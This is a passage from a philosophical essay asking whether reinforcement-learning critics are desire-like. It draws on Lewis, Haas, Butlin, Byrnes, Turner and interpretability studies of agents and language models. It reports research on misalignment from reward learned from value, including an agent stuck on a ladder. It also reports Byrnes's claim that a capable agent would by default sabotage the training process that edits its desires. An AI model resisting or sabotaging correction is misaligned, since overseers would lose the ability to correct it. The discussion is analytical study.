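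Lewis's target was the thesis that a rational person desires A exactly as strongly as she believes that A is good. Let G be the statement "A is good", P(G) its probability in her eyes and V(A) the strength of her desire, on a scale from 0 to 1. The thesis is then

V(A) = P(G)

Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, and *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) both set out a simpler argument that Lewis gave in 1996. It goes as follows:

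1. The thesis should still hold after the person learns that A is true. Her desire for A should then equal P(G|A), the probability of G given A.
2. Learning that A is true doesn't change how desirable A is, so her desire for A should also equal its old value, P(G).
3. It follows that P(G) = P(G|A).
4. Ordinary learning can make these two probabilities differ, so the thesis cannot hold in general.

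For example, suppose she considers four combinations equally likely: A and G both true, only A true, only G true, and neither true. Both P(G) and P(G|A) are ½. She then learns that at least one of A and G is true, which rules out the last combination. P(G) rises to ⅔, but P(G|A) is still ½. Her desire for A would need to have a strength of both ⅔ and ½ at once.

Step 2 is disputed. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* points out that in the decision theory Lewis used, desirability measures how welcome a piece of news would be. Once a person is certain of A, A is no longer news, so its desirability changes. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on ‘Desire as Belief’*, also argues that Lewis relied on a false assumption. Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's result but avoid it by letting what counts as good depend partly on the person's state of mind, so that G itself can change as she learns.

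Giving up step 2 doesn't save the original thesis, because *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* gives a separate counterexample to any version with only two levels of goodness. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposes that a rational person desires things in proportion to their expected goodness, and argues that this is consistent with decision theory.

An action value is an expectation of this kind. When the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the action value is the probability of success given the action. This has the form P(G|A), and the equation V(A) = P(G|A) does not lead to Lewis's contradiction.

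Lewis's argument therefore doesn't rule out that a critic's estimate measures desire. Broome's thesis doesn't establish that the estimate does so, because it relates a rational person's desires to her expectations without equating them. A follower of Hume could still argue that the critic only predicts reward and that some other part of the agent must supply the desire for it.

### Ends, means and value

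People have intrinsic desires for things they want for their own sake, and instrumental desires for things they want only as a means. A patient who takes a bitter medicine may have an intrinsic desire for health, but her desire for the medicine is only instrumental. If she learns that the medicine doesn't work, she should stop wanting it but still want to be healthy.

In reinforcement learning, the reward is supposed to represent ends. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, gives the example of chess, where a program can receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every other position. Keeping the queen earns no reward, but a position with an extra queen has a high value because it usually leads to a win.

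A value therefore combines the reward in a state with the rewards likely to follow. The junction has a value of 0.8 although the agent receives no reward there. If someone blocked both roads, its true value would fall to zero, even though the rewards at the ends of the roads hadn't changed. The value depends partly on how the environment works and on what the agent will do next, and the estimate alone doesn't show how much each contributes.

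Mixing value into the reward can have serious consequences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study a reward r̂ that is a blend of the true reward r and the value V under the best policy:

r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV

where β is between 0 and 1. (Rescaling r̂ or adding a constant makes no difference.) In their example, an agent waits in a first state until it can move on, passes through a middle state at a cost of 1, and reaches a goal with a large reward. It then returns to the start. It can also stay in the middle state, paying 1 at every step.

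Suppose the goal is worth 20 and the agent has a 1 in 15 chance of leaving the first state at each step. The task never ends, so value here means the total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. The table gives values relative to the first state.

| State | True reward | Value | Blend with β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | −1 | 16.8 | 1.7 |
| Goal | 20 | 18.9 | 19.8 |

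A full circuit takes 17 steps on average and earns about 1.1 per step in true reward and 1.3 in blended reward. Staying in the middle state earns 1.7 per step in blended reward, so an agent trained on the blend stays there. The agent then earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens however small the share of value in the blend, if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

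The values are correct, but the agent gets stuck because it receives the state's value as a reward again at every step. An agent that used the values in the ordinary way would not get stuck. Arriving in the middle state raises the value by 16.8 once, but staying there doesn't raise it again. Each extra step there would produce a TD error of about −2.1, which is the step's penalty of 1 plus the 1.1 that an average step would have gained.

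Reward learning from human choices can cause this confusion. People comparing two short clips of an agent's behaviour tend to prefer the one that ends in a more promising position, but the usual method assumes they judge only the rewards within each clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that when people compare single steps this way, the learned reward can equal the value plus a constant. They describe a similar failure in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent must use a ladder to reach a key. An agent trained on a learned reward climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The theorem about blends covers only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition to be too strict for most real systems.

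So if a critic's estimates are desires at all, they are mostly like the patient's desire for medicine. The middle state has a value of 16.8 only because it leads to the goal. Even an agent that chose every action by its critic would leave that state as soon as it could.

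## Which critics are like desires

Even a desire for a mere means has to move someone. If the patient predicted that the medicine would help her but had no tendency to take it, she would have a belief about the medicine and no desire for it. The same thought, applied to the five roles of a critic, gives a short argument:

1. A state is desire-like to the extent that it disposes the agent to choose what the state ranks highly.
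2. A critic that picks actions greedily, or scores the leaves of a search, does this at acting time.
3. A critic that serves as an actor's objective, or stands in for later reward, does it only at training time, by changing the actor.
4. A critic that serves purely as a baseline doesn't do it at all, even on average.

A critic can therefore be desire-like in one role and merely a prediction in another. In their text-generation system, Liu and colleagues took a PPO critic that had graded tokens and used it, with its parameters unchanged, to evaluate leaves. By this argument, the critic became desire-like when its role changed. Similarly, the same sheet of paper in Anscombe's story could be the detective's record one day and the shopper's list the next.

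The table compares what the action and learning theories of desire imply. The second column gives the effect of an error that, like edit two, raises the estimate for one turn but not the other.

| Role of the critic | Effect of the edit | Action theory | Learning theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | None on average | Not desire-like | Not desire-like |
| Stand-in for later reward (A2C, PPO) | Later actions may change, through the actor | Not desire-like | Derived desire at most: reaching a highly rated state works like an early reward |
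| Actor's objective (DDPG, SAC) | Later actions may change, through the actor | Not desire-like | Derived desire at most: the estimates guide all of the actor's learning |
| Greedy choice (Q-learning) | The next action may change | Desire-like | Derived desire at most, and only while the agent is learning |
| Leaf evaluation (tree search) | The next action may change, unless the search exposes the error | Desire-like | Derived desire at most, and only if search results train the network |

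The last column is marked "derived" because Schroeder's learning theory covers only intrinsic desires, which it ties to reward. A critic can at best pass a reward's influence back to earlier steps. The theories differ most about a critic that guides search after training, like the one in KARL, because it helps determine what the agent does next but no longer drives learning.

### Reward as the rival candidate

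Someone who accepts the learning theory will say that the argument examines the wrong component. In a talk, Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, identifies an agent's aims with its reward function and treats value estimates as predictions. Suppose cheese earns more reward than grapes. An agent may still go for the grapes by accident, or because it doesn't know which action leads to cheese, but it cannot choose grapes both knowingly and competently. By the same reasoning, the agent in edit two turns right out of ignorance and never stops aiming at the larger reward. Sripada adds that learning changes the estimates but cannot change the reward function, which is the standard that learning has to meet. (He concludes that such agents are not truly morally responsible for what they do.)

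In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan uses the learning theory to argue that actor-critic programs plausibly have desires. Tan first tries to show that treating something as a reward requires neither pleasure nor action. As evidence about pleasure, Tan cites an experiment in which people addicted to heroin pressed a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes for doses of morphine they had rated as worthless. The argument about action uses Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers, imaginary creatures that cannot move but feel hope on sunny days and despair on cloudy ones. If neither is essential, the learning signal remains. When researchers played rats a tone and then stimulated dopamine-releasing areas of their brains, the rats' auditory cortex became better at picking up that tone. Blocking the dopamine receptors in the auditory cortex prevented the change.

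The Weather Watchers are persuasive mainly because of their rich emotional lives. A program with a learning signal but no emotions or actions would be a much weaker example, so the Weather Watchers don't show that a learning signal is enough for desire.

The learning theory also has a problem with where the reward is located. In most programs the reward belongs to the training environment, and engineers can leave it behind when they deploy the agent. A trained Q-learner then still chooses actions by its estimates, so if the reward was the desire, the agent has lost its desires without any change in behaviour. Julia Haas, a philosopher at DeepMind, points out in *Reinforcement learning: A brief guide for philosophers of mind* that nothing outside an animal gives it points, so its brain presumably has to assign rewards to tastes and other sensations. The learning theory therefore fits animals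 much better than it fits a program whose reward came from a simulator.

Haas's own theory allows a critic's estimates to count as desires. She proposes that to desire something is to attribute either reward or expected value to it, below the level of awareness. Drinking coffee is rewarding, whereas grinding the beans has only expected value, so the theory covers desires for means as well as ends. Taken literally, though, it covers every critic in the table. The CoinRun critic gave its highest estimates just before the end wall, but the agent ran straight through, so it would be strained to say that the agent wanted to stay at the wall.

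Haas draws on research that describes the brain as comparing options in a common currency of value to choose between them. A version of her theory that required value to be used this way would make the critic's role in choosing actions matter again. She also suggests that philosophers may eventually do better to drop the word "desire" and speak of reward and expected value directly. This suggestion is attractive for programs because engineers can inspect both, but they would still have to say whether the program uses expected value to choose actions.

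### A belief about reward and a rule for choosing

A follower of Hume could treat a Q-learner's estimates as beliefs about reward and place the desire for reward in the step that picks the highest estimate. On this view, the agent in edit two has an ordinary desire and a false belief.

The step that picks the highest-scoring option is a poor candidate for a desire, because on its own it isn't about anything. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, assigns probabilities to 1,000 labels and picks the most probable one. When it picks "panda", nobody thinks it wants the picture to show a panda. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, uses AlexNet to work out what makes something an agent. During training, AlexNet's outputs don't affect which picture comes next, and the algorithm compares each output with the correct label. In reinforcement learning, the algorithm can credit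 an action for what it makes possible later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value.

AlexNet is also a counterexample to the first premise, since its score for "panda" disposes it to choose that label when the score is the highest. The premise should apply only to states that rank options by their consequences. Estimates of return do this by definition. The chess network that imitated Stockfish ranked moves by how likely Stockfish was to prefer them, so it doesn't clearly qualify.

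A better way to test for a separate desire for reward is to change the reward and tell the agent about the change without retraining it. If the agent's knowledge of routes is separate from its desire for what they lead to, it should switch routes immediately.

R-Max, an algorithm that Butlin discusses, keeps one table of where each action leads and another of the reward to expect in each state. It chooses by adding up the rewards along possible sequences of actions. If the reward on the left drops from 1.0 to 0, an engineer can make the agent turn right on its next trip by changing one entry in the reward table. If a landslide blocked the left road instead, the engineer would change the table of where actions lead.

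A Q-learner has no such division. Even if an engineer corrects the entry for the place on the left, the entry for the left turn is still 1.0. With a learning rate of 0.5, the agent turns left once more before that entry falls to 0.5 and the right turn has the higher entry. Because a Q-learner's estimates mix information about the world with information about reward, a low entry for the left turn could mean either that the reward is gone or that the road is gone. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) describes the separation between a description of the world and a reward function as the standard picture in reinforcement learning, and proposes that both could instead emerge together from an agent's goal.

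Tree search falls in between. The next action can change if the search reaches the state where the reward has changed and uses the new reward. If the search stops before that state, it relies on the critic's old estimate. Suppose engineers reversed the scoring of finished games in an AlphaZero-style chess program without retraining it. The program would play to lose near the end of a game, where the search could reach final positions, but it would still play to win in the opening.

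Animals sometimes pass this test and sometimes fail it. A rat that keeps pressing the lever when it is no longer hungry behaves like the Q-learner, but rats deprived of salt can adapt without trial and error. Steve Byrnes, in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, explains this with a two-layer system. One layer learns to predict the consequences of a plan, such as eating salt, and the other decides how desirable those consequences are, given the body's present needs. Hunger can then make every plan that leads to food more appealing, without the animal having to relearn the value of each.

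The test doesn't refute the follower of Hume, who can say that the Q-learner simply has an outdated belief. The same reply applies to R-Max, whose reward table is also a learned prediction, and to any agent that has to learn what is worth pursuing, so the objection has little to do with critics in particular. Still, the Q-learner's failure shows that it has no desire for reward that it could combine with new information. It seems fairest to call the critic and the picking step desire-like together. The picking step is the same in every greedy agent, so differences in the actions these agents choose come from the critic.

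### Whose aim is the reward?

Byrnes locates desires in the critic, at least for agents that plan with a learned model. He imagines an agent that starts with no desires and a simple-minded demon that has access to the reward signal and can edit the agent's desires. If the agent has 10 points of desire for something that brings a reward of −5, the demon lowers that desire. In reinforcement learning terms, the demon is the learning algorithm, and the agent's desires are its value function together with its predictions of immediate reward. The reward itself is an input to the demon and is not one of the agent's desires.

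For Sripada, edit two gives the agent a false belief about how to reach a fixed aim, while for Byrnes the engineer has changed what the agent wants, as the demon does. The disagreement is partly about words, but the two descriptions suggest different behaviour in an agent capable enough to understand its own training. If its aim were the reward, it should welcome corrections to its estimates, because they would bring it more reward. Byrnes expects that such an agent would by default try to sabotage the demon, because it would judge the coming edits by the desires it already had. The behaviour of an agent at the junction could not settle this, because that agent has no way to represent its own training.

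Byrnes counts as a desire anything in the agent's workings that leads it to do one thing rather than another when both are possible and under consideration. His verdict on planning agents follows almost directly from this definition, which also implies that an actor's preferences could be desires, even in an agent without a critic. He restricts his account to model-based agents because whether a model-free agent plans depends on the details of its network.

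On the model-free side, Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, rather than giving the agent a goal. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot each time it puts trash in a can. The robot is presumably processing information about trash when it earns the reward, so training strengthens its tendency to deal with trash. It has no particular tendency to seize the button.

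In a 2023 note, Turner limits the essay to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. In these methods, a critic affects the actor only through training, and his point about reward also applies to the critic, which shapes the actor without becoming its aim. The CoinRun agent fits this description well, since it pursued neither the coin nor the spot with the highest critic value.

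Turner contrasts this with value iteration, which repeatedly passes the value of each state back to neighbouring states. If a drug on the other side of the world brought an enormous reward, its value would eventually reach the agent's present location, and an agent that followed its estimates would have to set off to get it. He adds that this is guaranteed only if the agent explores more thoroughly than any real agent could survive. Even so, the agent's table of estimates determines what it does, as the second premise requires.

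The same idea appears in online discussions of AI alignment as the claim that MuZero's search wants plans that its value function scores highly, whether or not they would earn reward. This is right as long as it means that the search wants the plans themselves, not high scores. The current critic would score a plan to overwrite it with larger numbers, and there is no special reason for that score to be high.

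Search may also bring an agent closer to having desires in the full sense. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems plausibly meet the conditions for a minimal kind of agency, and that those that search forward with a model can act for reasons. In a search, the model predicts what would happen and the evaluations estimate how good it would be, so each can contribute separately to the choice, as beliefs and desires do. A Q-learner has only a single estimate that combines the two. But some of what we associate with purpose may not require planning. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that model-free agents can have intent, even though they act in the fast, automatic way that psychologists call System 1.

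### What a trained actor inherits

A trained PPO or DDPG agent behaves the same without its critic, so if the critic contained anything like a desire, the actor now seems to contain it. One reply is that the actor's preferences satisfy the first premise, because they dispose the agent to turn one way or the other. On this view, the critic caused a desire without being one, as an advertisement can.

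Another reply is that the actor has only a habit, which can persist after the desire that started it is gone. The changed-reward test can tell habit from desire in people. If a man who walks to the same café every morning is told that its coffee has become undrinkable, he will stay at home if he goes for the coffee, but may set out before he remembers if he goes out of habit. An actor that only maps states to actions contains nothing that such news could change, so it looks more like the man who goes out of habit.

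A Q-learner fails the same test, however, and Haas reports that researchers associate stored action values with the brain's habit system. So a greedy critic differs from a PPO critic only in that the agent consults it when acting, which is not the difference between desire and habit. A greedy critic may be a very inflexible desire, or a habit that consists of predictions.

An actor's history may matter too. Butlin's 2022 paper argues that a system that has stopped learning can still be an agent if its outputs result from a learning process that was sensitive to instrumental value. A second network that learned exactly the same behaviour by supervised imitation would not be an agent. Two actors with identical parameters could therefore differ in whether they are agents. By this standard, the grandmaster-level chess network that learned to predict Stockfish's evaluations is probably not an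 agent either, although it picks moves by their chance of winning.

The editing test classifies identical networks the same way, which is what we need for predicting what an agent will do next. Butlin looks at history because theories based only on immediate causes have trouble distinguishing AlexNet from a DQN agent, since neither does much reasoning before it produces an output. Restricting the first premise to rankings of consequences is another way to handle that case, but it requires an account of what makes a number an estimate of consequences, and the history of training is an obvious place to look for one.

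A parallel dispute about people concerns the view that human values are themselves the estimates of a critic in the brain. Heroin is a hard case for this view because the drug would excite the reward system even of someone who has never tried it and has no wish to. A defender can say that when this person considers the drug, the critic gives a very low score to the addiction that would follow. An opponent can say that the aversion is stored in learned ways of acting, which the critic helped to train but which now conflict with what it would register if the person took the drug. They disagree about whether the critic influences the person at the time of acting or through earlier training. Both accounts may be true of the same person, the first when the person is thinking ahead and the second when the person is acting out of habit.

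### When a policy and a critic are the same numbers

So far, policies and critics have been separate things. In one well-studied setting, each can be rewritten as the other. Schulman, Chen and Abbeel (2017), in *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning*, consider an agent that maximises reward minus a penalty, which is a temperature α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its policy π and some fixed reference policy π̄. Given a set of action values, the best policy has the same exponential form as SAC's target:

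π(a|s) = π̄(a|s) exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/α)

where V(s) = α log Σ_a π̄(a|s) exp(Q(s,a)/α). Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

Q(s,a) = V(s) + α log(π(a|s)/π̄(a|s))

If the reference policy at the junction turns each way half the time and α = 0.2, the estimates of 1.0 for left and 0.6 for right give a V of 0.887 and, as with SAC, an 88.1% chance of turning left. The estimate for left can also be recovered from the policy and V, because 0.2 × log(0.881/0.5) is 0.113, and adding 0.887 gives 1.0.

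The updates match as well. Q-learning in this setting reduces the squared error between Q and its target. If we replace Q in that error with the right-hand side above, the gradient splits into the policy gradient, multiplied by α, and the gradient of the squared error in V. This is the update of an actor-critic method that trains its actor and critic together.

The match holds on average, when the agent draws its actions from the current policy. It implies an unusual balance between the two parts. At α = 0.01, a common setting in A2C, the error in V gets a weight of 100 instead of the usual 0.5. Learning was unstable with the larger weight, so Schulman, Chen and Abbeel rescaled the gradients. They then built a form of Q-learning that closely matched how an actor-critic method learned on Atari games.

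The verdicts in the table don't depend on whether we call an agent's outputs action values or the logarithms of probabilities, because the editing test doesn't use those labels. When the same outputs can count as either, the agent has one set of numbers that determines its choices, and changing them can change its next action. A PPO agent has two sets of outputs, and editing the critic's doesn't change the next action. A PPO actor can also disagree with its critic partway through training, as the CoinRun agent showed, and this is consistent with the equivalence. But given the equivalence, anyone who counts a Q-learner's estimates as desire-like can't refuse to count an actor's preferences merely because they are probabilities.

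*Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) points out that the policy gradient determines Q except for a constant added to the values of all the actions in a state. Edit one adds such a constant, so for this choice the overall level of the estimates is only a prediction. The differences between the estimates both predict reward and guide the choice, so if anything in a critic has both directions of fit, these differences do.

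A second general objection is that no reinforcement learner can do without value. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, are responding to neuroscientists and psychologists who doubt that the brain stores action values and who recommend policy gradient methods as a model of behaviour without them. The policy gradient theorem contains Q, they reply. Even REINFORCE uses the observed return, which is an estimate of Q from a single sample. The agent can't use the immediate reward instead, except in bandit problems, where reward and value are the same. (Bandits are so common in behavioural experiments, they suggest, that this exception may have misled people.)

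Fox and Loewenstein call the values in REINFORCE volatile because the agent discards them after use. A Q-learner's policy is volatile in the same way. In a broad sense, every method has an actor and a critic, and the methods differ in which of the two they store.

This supports the argument from role more than it weakens it. Fox and Loewenstein say that policy gradient agents need value to learn but not to act, and the third premise relies on that distinction. A return that the agent uses once and discards is unlikely to be a desire anyway.

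Their paper raises a difficulty about what counts as the agent. They argue that when a policy gradient agent is used as a model of an organism, the agent is the whole algorithm, including the part that updates the policy. An animal never stops training, and if an actor-critic agent also updates after every step, a change in its critic can affect its behaviour two steps later. Acting "only through training" may then amount to a short delay. For such agents, it is better to treat how desire-like a critic is as a matter of degree. The distinction between critics that are like desires and those that are not is sharpest for a program that its developers train, freeze and deploy without its critic.

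### Evaluations inside the actor

Removing an agent's critic may not remove all evaluation. The actor is often a large network, and training may have built something like a critic inside it.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning in an agent that plays Sokoban on an 8 × 8 grid with four boxes and four targets. The agent has no explicit model of the game, and its recurrent network goes through three rounds of internal computation before each move. They required that a planning agent form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

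Researchers trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information out of a network's activations. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. They did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In one example, the network first formed an obvious but impossible route, then a longer one. When the researchers altered these internal plans, they could steer the agent into following the altered versions.

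An actor can evaluate plans as it acts, without a separate critic. Bush and colleagues give good evidence that the plans affect behaviour. Their evidence that the network evaluates plans is mostly that it drops or improves bad ones, and they did not isolate a number for how good each plan is.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) looked for action values in three language models, GPT-OSS-20B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, by training linear probes to rank the available actions. The models either moved around a 5 × 5 grid with hidden obstacles or shopped on a simulated website. In the grid, the value of a move depended on the length of the shortest route left after it, given what the model had seen so far. In the shop, the value of an action was the average reward from 40 sampled continuations.

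The probes often ranked the best action first when the model chose a worse one. In the grid this happened in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model, while the model chose the best action and the probe ranked a worse one first in under 2%. In the shop the figures were about 40% to 44% and 8% to 13%. Some of this gap is expected, because the researchers trained the probes, but not the models, to pick out the better action. A probe may also compute part of the answer from other information in the network. The probes did rank moves correctly where the agent had to detour around an obstacle, which a simple measure of distance gets wrong.

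Luo and colleagues then edited the activations, much as an engineer might edit a critic. Pushing them in the direction that the probe reads had weak and inconsistent effects on the model's choices. The researchers then learned how the activations change when the values of actions differ, and added that change instead. In the later layers, this shifted preferences towards the better action more reliably. When they used the probe to pick an action and the edit to promote it, the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid rose from 14% to 30%, and the larger one's average reward in the shop rose from 0.36 to 0.45. An extra rule, which replaced moves into known obstacles with the probe's highest-ranked valid move, may have contributed to the grid result.

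The model thus largely chooses without the signal that the probe reads, much as a PPO agent acts without its critic, even though the signal ranks the actions fairly well. The activations that respond to the second kind of edit are better candidates for something like a desire, though they might represent a leaning towards an action more than a judgement of its value.

Other signals inside language models resemble a state-value critic. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies a small set of "value neurons", whose activity predicts the expected value of the current state, and "dopamine neurons", whose activity predicts the TD error at each reasoning step. A state value alone can't determine the next step, and a neuron that merely predicts success would at most count as a belief. But the researchers also used the dopamine neurons to guide a search over reasoning steps,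 where a change in those neurons' activity could change which step the system takes next.
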